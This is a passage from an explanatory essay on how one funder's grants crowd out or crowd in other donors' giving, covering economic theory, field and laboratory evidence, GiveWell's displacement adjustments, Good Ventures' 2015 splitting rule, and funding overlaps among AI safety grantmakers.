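# Crowding out and crowding in: how one funder's money changes what others give in effective altruism and AI safety

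## What crowding out and crowding in mean, and what economists have measured

Crowding out happens when one funder's money leads others to give less to the same thing than they otherwise would, and crowding in happens when it leads them to give more. Both terms come from an older debate about whether government spending reduces private investment. A government that borrows to spend competes with firms for savings, and if interest rates rise as a result, some firms drop projects they would have built. Economists who follow John Maynard Keynes reply that public spending takes little away from firms when workers and factories are idle. It can then increase private investment by raising demand or by providing the roads and ports that make a new factory worth building.

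Economists who study charity use the same terms for gifts. Suppose a foundation gives a shelter $100. If the shelter's other donors respond by cutting their gifts by a total of $30, the grant has crowded out 30 cents on the dollar and the shelter ends up $70 better off. If they give $30 more instead, the grant has crowded in 30 cents on the dollar and the shelter gains $130. Both figures depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, including what the other funders would have done with their money. Nobody can observe this directly. The displaced $30 may go to another charity that does just as much good, so a high rate of crowding out doesn't by itself mean the grant was wasted.

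The problem is acute in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where a dollar does the most good. A few large donors can often fill most of a charity's funding gap (the additional money it could use well). The largest is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures and other donors on their grants, including grants for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Someone who gives $1,000 to a charity that Good Ventures also supports may just save Good Ventures $1,000. Effective altruists call this "funging", from "fungibility". The charity evaluator GiveWell uses "leverage" for the case where a grant brings in other people's money.

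### The neutrality result

The theory starts with Peter Warr (1983), Russell Roberts (1984), and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986), who showed that under certain conditions a tax-funded grant to a charity changes nothing.

Ann and Ben each have $100 and each give $30 to a shelter, so the shelter has $60. The state then taxes each of them $10 and gives the $20 to the shelter. Ann has $90 left, and if she cuts her gift to $20, she still keeps $70. If Ben does the same, the shelter still has $60, with $20 from the state and $40 in gifts. Both are back at the outcome they chose before the tax, so neither has a reason to give a different amount.

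The general proof counts Ann's tax as part of her contribution to the shelter. Her income is *w*, she keeps *x*, she gives *g* and she pays *t* in tax. Without the tax, she chooses *x* and *g* so that *x* + *g* = *w*. With the tax, her budget is *x* + (*g* + *t*) = *w*, and the shelter gets *g* + *t* from her. This is the same choice with *g* + *t* in place of *g*, so she keeps the same amount and the shelter gets the same total. Each dollar of tax therefore reduces her gift by a dollar.

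This works only if several conditions hold. Ann and Ben must care only about what they keep and what the shelter has in total, whoever supplied it. They must know about the grant. The tax must fall on people who already give, and take no more from each than that person was giving. The shelter must carry on as before.

A foundation's grant differs because the foundation taxes nobody. Suppose it gives the shelter $20 while Ann and Ben still have $100 each. How much they now give depends on their tastes, so suppose also that each likes to give until the shelter's total is six-sevenths of what he or she keeps. That fits their choices before the grant, when each kept $70 and the shelter had $60. With the grant, they reach that point by giving $23 each, which leaves each of them with $77 and the shelter with $66. Their combined gifts fall from $60 to $46, so the grant has crowded out $14, or 70%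 of its value.

A foundation's grant therefore still crowds out donations, but less than a tax-funded grant would, and the difference shrinks as the number of donors grows. If a hundred people with Ann's income and tastes supported the shelter, each would cut a small gift by about 20 cents, and the foundation's $20 would leave the shelter with only about 17 cents more. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, treats foundations as a special case because donors would have a different reason for cutting back. Households may regard a government subsidy as something they have already paid for, but if they give less after a foundation's grant, it would be because the grant has reduced the need.

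### Warm glow, and the gap between laboratory and field

The model's prediction that a $20 grant adds only 17 cents is hard to believe, and James Andreoni argued in 1988 that this model, which economists call pure altruism, fails to explain many simple facts about giving. In papers published in 1989 and 1990, he added "warm glow", the pleasure people get from the act of giving as well as from its result. Ann now cares about *g* itself, as well as *x* and the shelter's total. A dollar that the state takes from her and gives to the shelter brings her no warm glow, so it is a poor substitute for a dollar she gives. After a $10 tax, she therefore cuts her gift by less than $10.

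In *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* (IZA World of Labor), Julia Bredtmann and Fernanda Martínez Flores describe an experiment that isolates this motive. Each participant had $10 to divide between themselves and a charity of their choice. For every dollar a participant gave, the experimenters gave the charity a dollar less, so the charity received the same total regardless. A pure altruist would keep the full $10, but participants gave away about a fifth of it on average.

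The neutrality result also fails when the tax falls on people who give nothing, even if donors' motives stay the same. If the state had collected its $20 from a neighbour who never gives to the shelter, the neighbour would have had no gift to cut. Ann and Ben would then be in the same position as after the foundation's grant, and the shelter would end up with $66.

In a typical laboratory test of crowding out, researchers give participants a small sum to split between themselves and a public good, force part of it into the public good as a "tax", and measure how much voluntary gifts fall. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled such experiments and, separately, studies of real donations. In the experiments, each extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in private giving, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents.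 In the non-experimental data, each extra dollar was associated with 6 cents more. About two-thirds of all estimates showed crowding out and one-third showed crowding in.

Part of that gap comes from the conditions in laboratory experiments, where participants have few fellow donors and clear information about the tax. In the experiments reviewed in IZA World of Labor, crowding out was small when participants could not see where the charity's other money came from, and complete when the experimenters told them it came from a tax on their own endowment. Outside the laboratory, most donors know very little about the grants a charity receives, and they can't adjust their giving in response to grants they don't know about.

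But the field studies have the opposite bias. A hurricane brings in both public grants and private gifts, and a well-run charity attracts both. Either would look like crowding in if a study simply compared grants with gifts. When Abigail Payne corrected for this in a 1998 study of American charities, by statistically isolating changes in grants that had causes outside the charity, her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to around 50 cents on the dollar. An average of plus 6 cents across studies of mixed quality is therefore weak evidence that crowding out is absent. De Wit and colleagues conclude that looking for "the" crowding-out effect is not very useful, because it varies so much with the setting.

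Laboratory experiments may be the better guide to how large foundations behave, because a few big funders who read one another's grant announcements and talk to the same charities resemble a small, well-informed group more than they resemble the general public. This is only an inference, since de Wit and colleagues describe research on how foundations, businesses and households affect one another's giving as rare. One experiment in the IZA World of Labor review did involve a foundation and no tax. Participants received $40 and could give some of it towards books for a child whose house had suffered a fire. They knew that a foundation would give a set amount, which ranged from $4 to $48. When the foundation gave little, extra money from it crowded out participants' gifts dollar for dollar. When it gave more, extra money crowded out less. This fits warm glow, because once the foundation has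 covered most of the need, people who still give do so largely for the sake of giving.

### Charities that stop asking, and governments that move their budgets

Crowding out can come from the recipient as well as from donors. Most charity managers dislike fundraising, and rating agencies mark charities down for spending heavily on it, so a large grant gives managers a welcome reason to do less of it. Donations then fall even though no donor has changed their mind about giving.

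Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to separate this from crowding out by donors. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in human services, housing and similar fields, and estimated three quantities:

- *A*, the change in donations for each dollar of government grants: −0.757.
- *B*, the donations that each extra dollar of fundraising brings in: 5.644.
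- *C*, the change in fundraising for each dollar of grants: −0.141.

Multiplying *B* by *C* gives the donations lost through weaker fundraising, about 80 cents per dollar of grant. Subtracting that from *A* leaves the change in giving that donors made on their own, a gain of about 4 cents. A charity that receives $1,000 loses about $757 in gifts, nearly all of it because the charity chose to ask for less. It also saves $141 in fundraising costs, so its budget for services rises by about $384.

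The estimate of 76 cents in total crowding out is uncertain. A plain regression on the same data shows no crowding out, and the 76 cents appears only when Andreoni and Payne isolate changes in grants that come from the seniority of a state's members of Congress. Seniority predicts grants rather weakly (an F-statistic of 7.13, where econometricians often want at least 10), though the instruments pass the paper's other tests. The standard error implies a range from about 18 cents to $1.34. Adding environmental charities raises the estimate to $1.26, and leaving out crime and legal charities lowers it to 55 cents. The share due to reduced fundraising is more stable, staying above 70% of the total in every variant they tried. However, the sample contains only charities that do some fundraising, and a small research group funded by two or three grants has little fundraising to cut.

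In contrast, a British study that IZA World of Labor also summarises found that grants did not displace charities' other income, and that medium-sized charities even attracted a little more. It covered 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, and compared the incomes of winners and losers before and after the decision. The two groups' incomes had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. The lottery's money comes from ticket buyers rather than taxes, so in that respect these grants are closer to a foundation's than those in the American data.

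If the charities in the American data did cut their fundraising, a funder can easily address this by making its grant conditional on the charity keeping up its private income, as Andreoni and Payne suggest. Such terms are harder to impose on a government, which also has more ways to respond. For example, a finance ministry that sees donors paying for clinics can move its own money to roads or repaying debt.

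*Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) used two statistical models and spending data from the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund for 1995 to 2006. It estimated that for each dollar of health aid given to governments, the governments shifted between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own funds to other uses. Where non-governmental organisations received most of the aid, government health spending appeared to rise instead. Low-income countries' own health spending doubled over the same period, but aid can displace government spending even while that spending grows, if it would have grown faster without the aid.

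The data are poor, with whole years often missing for the poorest countries and figures from the two institutions that are hard to reconcile. In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid published a reanalysis which concluded that outliers and questionable data drove the finding. They withdrew it within weeks, explaining in *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) that the regression they reported had left out the intended controls for fixed differences between countries. With those controls included, the effect was about as large and as statistically significant as in the original study. Both sides returned to the subject in January 2013, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* and Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*. The second group, which included members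 of the original team, stood by the evidence for displacement but wanted better data and methods before anyone gave a firm estimate of its size.

Newer work on low- and middle-income countries finds an effect in the same direction. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* finds that health aid which passes through government budgets displaces some government health spending, and that health aid modestly reduces what patients pay out of their own pockets, both measured relative to the size of the economy.

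### Lead gifts and crowding in

A grant can also make other people's gifts more worthwhile, most simply by covering a fixed cost. If a clinic costs $1 million to build, raising $200,000 isn't enough to build it. Someone with $1,000 to give therefore has little reason to go first, and donors can sensibly wait for one another until someone makes a large early gift. Paying a charity's overheads may work in a similar way, although the motive is different. *Factors impacting effective altruism* describes a study by Uri Gneezy and colleagues in which more people gave, and gave more in total, when they heard that another donor had already paid a charity's overhead costs.

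The other way a large gift can crowd in donations is by giving small donors information. They can't easily tell a good charity from a bad one, while a large donor can afford to find out. In Lise Vesterlund's 2003 model, small donors therefore treat a large public gift as evidence of quality, which can outweigh the temptation to let the large donor pay. Andreoni added in 2006 that when quality comes in many grades, only an extraordinarily large gift is convincing.

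In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2020) tested the idea with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build up farms and businesses. In December 2009 the charity wrote to 61,466 Americans who had never given to it. Every letter offered a match of $2 for each dollar given. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and half said the donor was anonymous. Because the match was the same in both groups, any difference in response had to come from naming the foundation.

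| Letters | Gave within three months | Raised per letter |
|---|---|---|
| New prospects, anonymous match | 0.84% | $0.31 |
| New prospects, Gates match | 1.06% | $0.44 |
| Past donors, no match | 0.47% | $0.16 |
| Past donors, Gates match | 0.86% | $0.28 |

The lower half of the table comes from a second mailing, to 51,971 past donors. Karlan and List ran it to rule out the possibility that the Gates letter had looked good only because an anonymous match put people off. Economists usually model a match as a price cut, but a temporary price cut would not explain why the difference persisted after the match ended in both mailings. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) pools 137 estimates of how giving responds to its price under matches and rebates, a framework that does not cover responses to the donor's name. Earlier fundraising experiments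 also fit the signalling account. Karlan and List found in 2007 that a match raised giving but a more generous match raised it no further, and Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found in 2011 that simply announcing a lead gift brought in more from other donors than offering a match.

It is less certain that the name worked as a signal of quality. The effect was concentrated among people who had given to other poverty charities with Gates support, and who presumably knew something about the foundation. That favours the signalling explanation over a general fascination with the famous. But when Karlan and List surveyed a national sample in 2020, the results were mixed. Hearing that the Gates Foundation was a major donor raised the share who rated TechnoServe "very good" or "excellent" by 7 percentage points from 27%, with a standard error of 4 points, but did not change the average score on a five-point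 scale. Telling people that the foundation had researched the charity before giving weakened the result, although it should have strengthened the signal.

Over three months, letters naming the Gates Foundation as the matching donor raised only about $4,000 more than letters offering an anonymous match, with roughly 30,700 letters sent in each group. Karlan and List counted only gifts to TechnoServe, so some of that money may otherwise have gone to other charities. The donors who responded also had no previous connection to TechnoServe and gave about $40 each. A foundation with its own research staff has much less to learn from another foundation's name.

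## How GiveWell estimates displacement and how Good Ventures responded to it

GiveWell decides on grants one at a time, so an average rate of crowding out doesn't help it much. It has to judge whether someone else would pay for a particular bed-net campaign in a particular country. In its early years, it declined to quantify this judgment.

### From counting every cost to guessing at probabilities

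GiveWell's December 2011 blog post *Leverage in charity* described two charities that claimed leverage in opposite ways. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms, had received donated drugs, so its donors only had to pay for delivery. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) bought bed nets and left its partners to pay for shipping and distribution, so the partners got free nets. Donors on either side could believe they were drawing in the other side's money. GiveWell gave an extreme example in which a charity asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give, and tells each person that their dollar has leverage of 50 million to one.

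GiveWell warned that a donor who hears a claim of leverage may have the direction of influence wrong. If another funder puts in $9 for every $1 from small donors, it probably wants the project badly enough to cover the last tenth itself, in which case the small donors are only saving it money. The higher the claimed leverage, the more likely this is. GiveWell knew of no reliable way to tell who was influencing whom, so it counted all costs from all sources, including donated drugs at their market price.

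Between 2014 and 2016 GiveWell started making exceptions. It counted only half the cost of the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets, left out drug companies' costs, and rated AMF lower because other funders had picked up some of the distributions that AMF had considered but not funded. By the end of 2016 these adjustments were scattered across the model and hard to find or check. In 2017 GiveWell replaced them with two explicit estimates for every charity: the probability that the charity causes governments and aid agencies to spend more or less on a programme, and the value of what that money would otherwise have bought.

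GiveWell explained the change with an invented example. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The cost of saving a life depends on the method:

- Counting all costs, as in 2011: $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 each.
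- Counting half of the government's costs, as in 2014–16, because its alternative was half as effective: $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 each.
- Counting only the charity's costs and subtracting the 250 lives, as from 2017: $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 each.

Only the 2017 method measures the counterfactual, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that the government wouldn't have bought the pills itself. If the government would have paid the full $10,000, the charity's money frees $5,000 of government money, which saves 250 lives elsewhere, and the cost is $20 a life. GiveWell had warned about this situation in 2011, and it makes the same gift look three times as expensive.

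GiveWell's adjustments at the end of 2017, compared with counting all costs equally, included these:

| Charity | Adjustment | GiveWell's reason |
|---|---|---|
| SCI | 2x | Governments and drug companies bear about 60% of the costs, and would mostly have used the resources less well |
| Deworm the World | 1.4x | The same, for about 40% of the costs |
| GiveDirectly (cash transfers to poor people) | 1x | It probably neither displaces nor attracts money |
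| Malaria Consortium (malaria medicine) | 0.98x | It might displace government money, but probably doesn't |
| AMF | 0.8x | Other funders cover some of the distributions it turns down |

An adjustment of 2x makes a charity look twice as cost-effective. The adjustments for government money rely on a guess that it would otherwise do about 75% as much good as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and GiveWell said it had little confidence in that number. The penalty for AMF reflects an estimate that, without AMF, the marginal net distribution had only a 40% chance of going unfunded. The method also covers only short-term effects. If a charity proves that a new programme works and a government adopts it ten years later as a result, the model doesn't count that benefit, although GiveWell considered such effects informally.

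### What displacement does to the value of a grant

The logic of the penalty fits in one line. This formula is a simplification and not GiveWell's own:

net value = (1 − *p*)*V* + *pC*

Here *V* is the value of the programme, *p* is the chance that another funder would have paid for it, and *C* is the value of that funder's next-best use of the money. The grant achieves *V* if nobody else would have paid, but only *C* if another funder would have, because the programme would have happened anyway and the grant just frees that funder's money for something else.

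GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, from June 2024, gives estimates for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, in which young children receive monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the rainy months when most malaria occurs. The most likely alternative funders are the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the US President's Malaria Initiative. GiveWell put the chance that one of them would step in at 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It estimated that the Global Fund's alternative spending would be about 14% as valuable as the malaria programme. A grant is therefore worth 0.83*V* in Sokoto and 0.44*V* in Togo.

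GiveWell rated the programme at about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo. If displacement were the only difference between the two places, Togo's rating would be about 16, so other differences, possibly including cost, must explain the rest of the gap. Among grants made in March 2024, GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) lists one in Togo at $12 per child treated and one in Borno, another Nigerian state, at $6.

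The formula gives slightly larger penalties than GiveWell's full model. In GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), the chance that others would pay ranges from 10% to 65% by location, and the resulting penalty ranges from 7% to 51%. The formula would give penalties of 9% to 56%.

The weak point is *p*. When a reader asked whether GiveWell's percentages were arbitrary, Chandler Brotak of GiveWell replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". Researchers form them by talking to officials and other funders and by following trends in malaria funding. GiveWell does publish ranges. For Burkina Faso, the penalty is 43%, with a middle range of 23% to 64%. Varying the penalty alone across that range lowers the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 24 times that of cash transfers to 11 times.

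A better method would be to count how many of the programmes GiveWell turned down got funding elsewhere. GiveWell has done this occasionally, as with AMF's distributions, but in early 2024 it had not yet done so systematically for malaria medicine. Even that count would mislead if other funders also found the rejected programmes unattractive. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Research Strategy”* mentions another approach, a grant to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, to study why other funders pass over the opportunities that GiveWell supports.

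In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for AMF to supply bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of it. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy up to 92 million nets, but only about 46 million of them will be additional to those that would have been supplied without the grant. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million either way, but with the grant most of that will go to delivering AMF's nets rather than to buying and delivering its own. The grant therefore costs about $6 per additional net, although AMF pays only a little over $2 to buy one. AMF projected that 31 million nets would be distributed without its help, which would imply a larger gain than GiveWell estimates.

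This halving doesn't include the risk that the Global Fund will give less, which GiveWell treats separately and lists first among its uncertainties about the grant. GiveWell expects to provide roughly two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the country, up from 36% in the previous round, and the Global Fund might respond by cutting its own commitment, now or in a later round. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* points out that the Global Fund gives no single country more than 10% of its malaria money. This cap is a good reason to think the Global Fund couldn't have filled the gap alone, but it doesn't stop the Fund from giving less.

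### The giver's dilemma and the 2015 rule

GiveWell can only guess what the Global Fund will do. But it was advising Good Ventures, so it had to recommend how the foundation, a very large donor, should behave towards thousands of small ones.

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from December 2014, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns that the other is going to fill it, that donor has reason to give nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so both do best by hiding their plans and waiting. GiveWell's preferred solution was for them to be honest and pay half each.

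GiveWell had just tried this on a real case. It thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season. A donor told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, and wanted SCI's total to get as close as possible to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, so the donor in effect openly accepted a crowding-out rate of 50%.

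Nobody can negotiate like that with thousands of people. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who also led Open Philanthropy, compared three rules that Good Ventures could follow instead. Suppose a charity has a gap of $10 million and small donors give it $4 million:

| Rule | Good Ventures gives | Charity receives | Effect of one more dollar from a small donor |
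|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap remains | $6 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Matching: give $1 for each $1 | $4 million | $8 million | $2 |
| Splitting: give half the gap, whatever others do | $5 million | $9 million | $1 |

Funging fills the gap, but it gives small donors a reason to leave once they understand it. Karnofsky expected that most would never notice, but he didn't want to offer them something that appealed only to people who misunderstood it. Matching rewards small donors but lets them decide how much Good Ventures gives and to which charities, so Good Ventures could end up giving far too much or too little. Karnofsky chose splitting, which leaves part of the gap open but neither rewards nor discourages small donors.

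Under the rule, Good Ventures would fill all of the "must-fund" gaps, which came to $24.9 million, because filling them mattered more than anyone's incentives. It would also give at least half of the total needed to fill all the gaps that clearly beat cash transfers and suited individual donors. That half came to about $44.4 million. Because this was the larger figure, it became the recommendation. The first $24.9 million went to the must-fund gaps and the remaining $19.5 million to the next priorities. Karnofsky admitted that 50% was fairly arbitrary, and this was partly deliberate, because basing the share on what small donors seemed likely to give would have been another form of funging.

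The following May, Karnofsky asked the economist S. Nageeb Ali about the choice. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, Ali hadn't come across splitting before but found it defensible. He thought that under funging, donors might take a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference, much as people in laboratory games gradually approach the predicted outcome over repeated rounds. The notes also describe a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half, wait, and then fund part of what was left.

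### How splitting turns into funging

Under splitting, a small donor's dollar adds a full dollar within a single year, but Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell on Open Philanthropy, showed on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2016) that it adds less over time if unfilled gaps carry over. Suppose someone gives $100 after Good Ventures has paid its half. Next year's gap is $100 smaller than it would have been, so Good Ventures gives $50 less. The year after that it gives $25 less, and then $12.50 less. After three years, the $100 has left the charity only $12.50 better off.

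Not every need waits, of course. A child who goes without a net this year can't be protected retroactively. Let *d* be the share of the unfilled gap that lapses each year. Of the $100, a share *d* meets needs that would otherwise have lapsed in the first year. The rest meets needs that would have carried over, and Good Ventures would have filled half of those. The other half faces the same odds the next year, and so on. The series adds up to

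$100 × 2*d* / (1 + *d*)

If 10% of the gap lapses each year, the gift is worth $18.18. At 25% it is worth $40, and at 50% it is worth $66.67. The donor gets the full $100 only if the whole gap lapses within the year. In the other direction, one reader pointed out that early money can help a young charity grow, which makes next year's gap larger.

GiveWell had anticipated part of this in 2014, when it acknowledged that a gift now might lead Good Ventures to give less the next year, but it considered the link too weak to matter much. Funding a fixed percentage of each year's gap strengthens that link, because the size of the gap directly determines the size of the grant. Shulman suggested that Good Ventures could pay half of only the *new* gap each year, though this would mean less control over how much charities received. Under any approach, Shulman wanted GiveWell to deal with the assurances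 it had already given donors.

The splitting rule lasted one year. From 2016, Good Ventures gave to GiveWell's charities out of a budget that no longer depended on the size of their funding gaps. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended $50 million, mainly on other grounds. He suspected that Good Ventures' last dollar might do more good than a gift to GiveWell's charities today. As a rough illustration, he imagined four independent ways it could do five times as much good, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which gives the last dollar an expected value 1.7 times that of a gift today. Taken alone, this estimate favoured giving very little. He kept the sum close to the previous year's because he didn't trust the estimate and didn't want charities to suffer every time he changed his mind. Splitting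 remained his default for hard coordination problems elsewhere.

### Would crowding out small donors be so bad?

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* (February 2017), Ben Hoffman questioned the aim of the rule. Good Ventures had so much more money than GiveWell's other donors that Hoffman put its fair share at more than 80%. Hoffman also argued that crowding out those donors would be a benefit if they were good judges of charities, because they could find things that Good Ventures had missed. If they weren't, their support was no evidence of the charities' quality, and losing them would cost only the money. Hoffman worried more about the crowding out of attention, and knew of several effective altruists who had held back from investigating a charity for fear of interfering with Open Philanthropy.

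Karnofsky replied in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything, so he thought current shares were a poor guide to a fair long-run split. He also feared that other donors would leave each cause Good Ventures entered. He said that with full funding, Good Ventures' own dollars would have done slightly more good but small donors' dollars would have done less, and he guessed that the loss would have been larger than the gain.

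A little algebra shows what they disagree about. Let *V* now be the good that a dollar does at GiveWell's top charities, *L* the good done by Good Ventures' last dollar and *S* the good done by small donors' next choice. If full funding takes *G* extra dollars from Good Ventures and drives away *D* dollars from small donors, it achieves an extra

*G*(*V* − *L*) − *D*(*V* − *S*)

In 2015 Karnofsky thought *V* was only slightly above *L*, so the first term was small and a modest drop from *V* to *S* was enough to outweigh it. By the end of 2016 he thought *L* was probably above *V*, which would make the first term negative. Full funding would then make sense only if small donors' next choices were better than GiveWell's top charities. Hoffman's scouts might find better options, but the typical GiveWell donor, who according to Karnofsky often doesn't know what Open Philanthropy is, seems unlikely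 to.

But *S* isn't fixed. Maxwell Fritz, commenting on the 2015 post, wanted Good Ventures to fill the top gaps and GiveWell to give the public a second list. Donors who followed that list would lose only the difference between GiveWell's best options and its next best. Karnofsky said he had a good sense of where most of the small donors' money would otherwise go, but nobody in the exchange gave data on *S* or *D*. The academic evidence on warm glow suggests that many donors would keep giving anyway, which would make *D* small.

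### The $1 billion allocation of 2026

GiveWell now tells donors about a kind of displacement it once tried to avoid. In 2014, it objected to letting Good Ventures wait until the end of the giving season to donate, because a gift to one charity would then just shift other money to another. Today GiveWell distributes several hundred million dollars a year, and it says donors' gifts often have this effect. If someone gives $50 to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements, GiveWell may need to send that charity $50 less and can send AMF $50 more, though the donor has still added $50 to the total.

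In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It described this as a one-off surge, made chiefly because it expected Good Ventures and other funders to have much more to give in future. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving concedes that some other donors may take their money elsewhere now that GiveWell's marginal grants will do less good per dollar. It calls some of that reaction rational and hopes that others will "pick up the baton". The document contains no estimate of how much money might leave and no rule like the one from 2015. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell asks donors for more money and doesn't discuss displacement.

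The surge affects small donors mainly through GiveWell's funding threshold. GiveWell sets the threshold so that it can fund everything above it. As it came to expect more money in 2026, it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6. An extra dollar given to a grant at the threshold therefore does a quarter less good than before, even if nobody cuts their giving in response. Most of GiveWell's grants are well above the threshold.

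Small donors' gifts to GiveWell could still displace Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving wants its threshold for global health grants to match GiveWell's, and plans to move money between its own grants and GiveWell if the thresholds diverge. If small donors gave GiveWell a great deal more, GiveWell's threshold would fall and Coefficient Giving would have a reason to send it less. The small donors' gifts would still keep most of their value. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving's threshold was equivalent to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so even if a dollar given at GiveWell's threshold of 6 displaced a whole dollar of Coefficient Giving's money, the displaced dollar would do about three quarters as much good elsewhere.

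## Open Philanthropy and other private funders of AI safety

In global health, Karnofsky worried mainly that Good Ventures would displace thousands of small donors. In AI safety, Good Ventures can also displace other professional grantmakers, who read the same applications. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often about 80% of the funding of the groups it supported. People writing about the field in April 2026 still used the estimate of more than half.

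The other private funders are much smaller than Coefficient Giving. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round, which came to $34.3 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund collects applications and has outside assessors recommend grants to donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

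If Good Ventures gives less to a project because another grantmaker has funded it, that grantmaker is more likely than a small donor to notice, and then has a reason to avoid anything Good Ventures might support. But Coefficient Giving is short of staff. Its technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants in late 2025, a year in which it gave out more than $140 million, up from $40 million in 2024. When nobody there has time to assess a project, a smaller funder's grant to it doesn't displace Coefficient Giving's money.

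### The $200,000 case

The best-documented case of displacement dates from late 2022 or early 2023. An AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a quick-grants scheme. Open Philanthropy then offered to fund the project's lower budget minus $200,000. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid that lower budget in full, the smaller fund's grant added nothing to the project and saved Open Philanthropy $200,000.

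This account comes from an anonymous person involved in the project. An earlier version incorrectly stated that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant it had already promised, and the person who published it apologised.

The insider found it roughly understandable that Open Philanthropy didn't want to pay the full amount, but objected that it had made the deduction without talking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy could spend the $200,000 on other things it liked, while that fund lost the chance to put more money into its own priorities. The insider also regretted not making clear that part of the $200,000 wasn't tied to the programme Open Philanthropy was considering, so a misunderstanding may explain some of the deduction.

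An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that they couldn't identify the project. They agreed that deducting all of another grantmaker's money after agreeing to fund something was bad, but wanted to know more before judging this case. In the corrected version, Open Philanthropy hadn't yet agreed to anything.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought such deductions were sometimes right. Open Philanthropy had reduced a grant for his salary by the amount of a smaller grant from another funder, which he thought fair because he only needed to cover a fixed period of work. He also pointed out that too much money can harm a project. A group that would do well with $100,000 might try to grow too fast with $200,000, so if another funder had already provided the first $100,000, Open Philanthropy could do harm by adding the second. But Nanda accepted that deductions tempt applicants to hide their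 other funding.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund himself. He thought that deducting the full amount was quite bad, and described the rule he follows when he and another funder have similar budgets but disagree about how much a group should get. If their targets are *A* and *B*, each pays half of its own target and the group receives

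*A*/2 + *B*/2

Under Habryka's rule, if one funder wants a group to have $400,000 and another wants it to have $1 million, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $500,000, so the group gets $700,000. Each extra dollar the first funder wants the group to have adds 50 cents to that total. If the second funder instead topped the group up to $1 million, the first funder's decision would not change the total.

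Either funder could move the total closer to the amount it wants by misstating its target. The second could bring the group's funding to $1 million by claiming to want $1.6 million, though this would raise its own contribution from $500,000 to $800,000. Habryka's rule also doesn't settle the $200,000 case, because Open Philanthropy's budget was so much larger than the other fund's.

### Matches and caps on one funder's share

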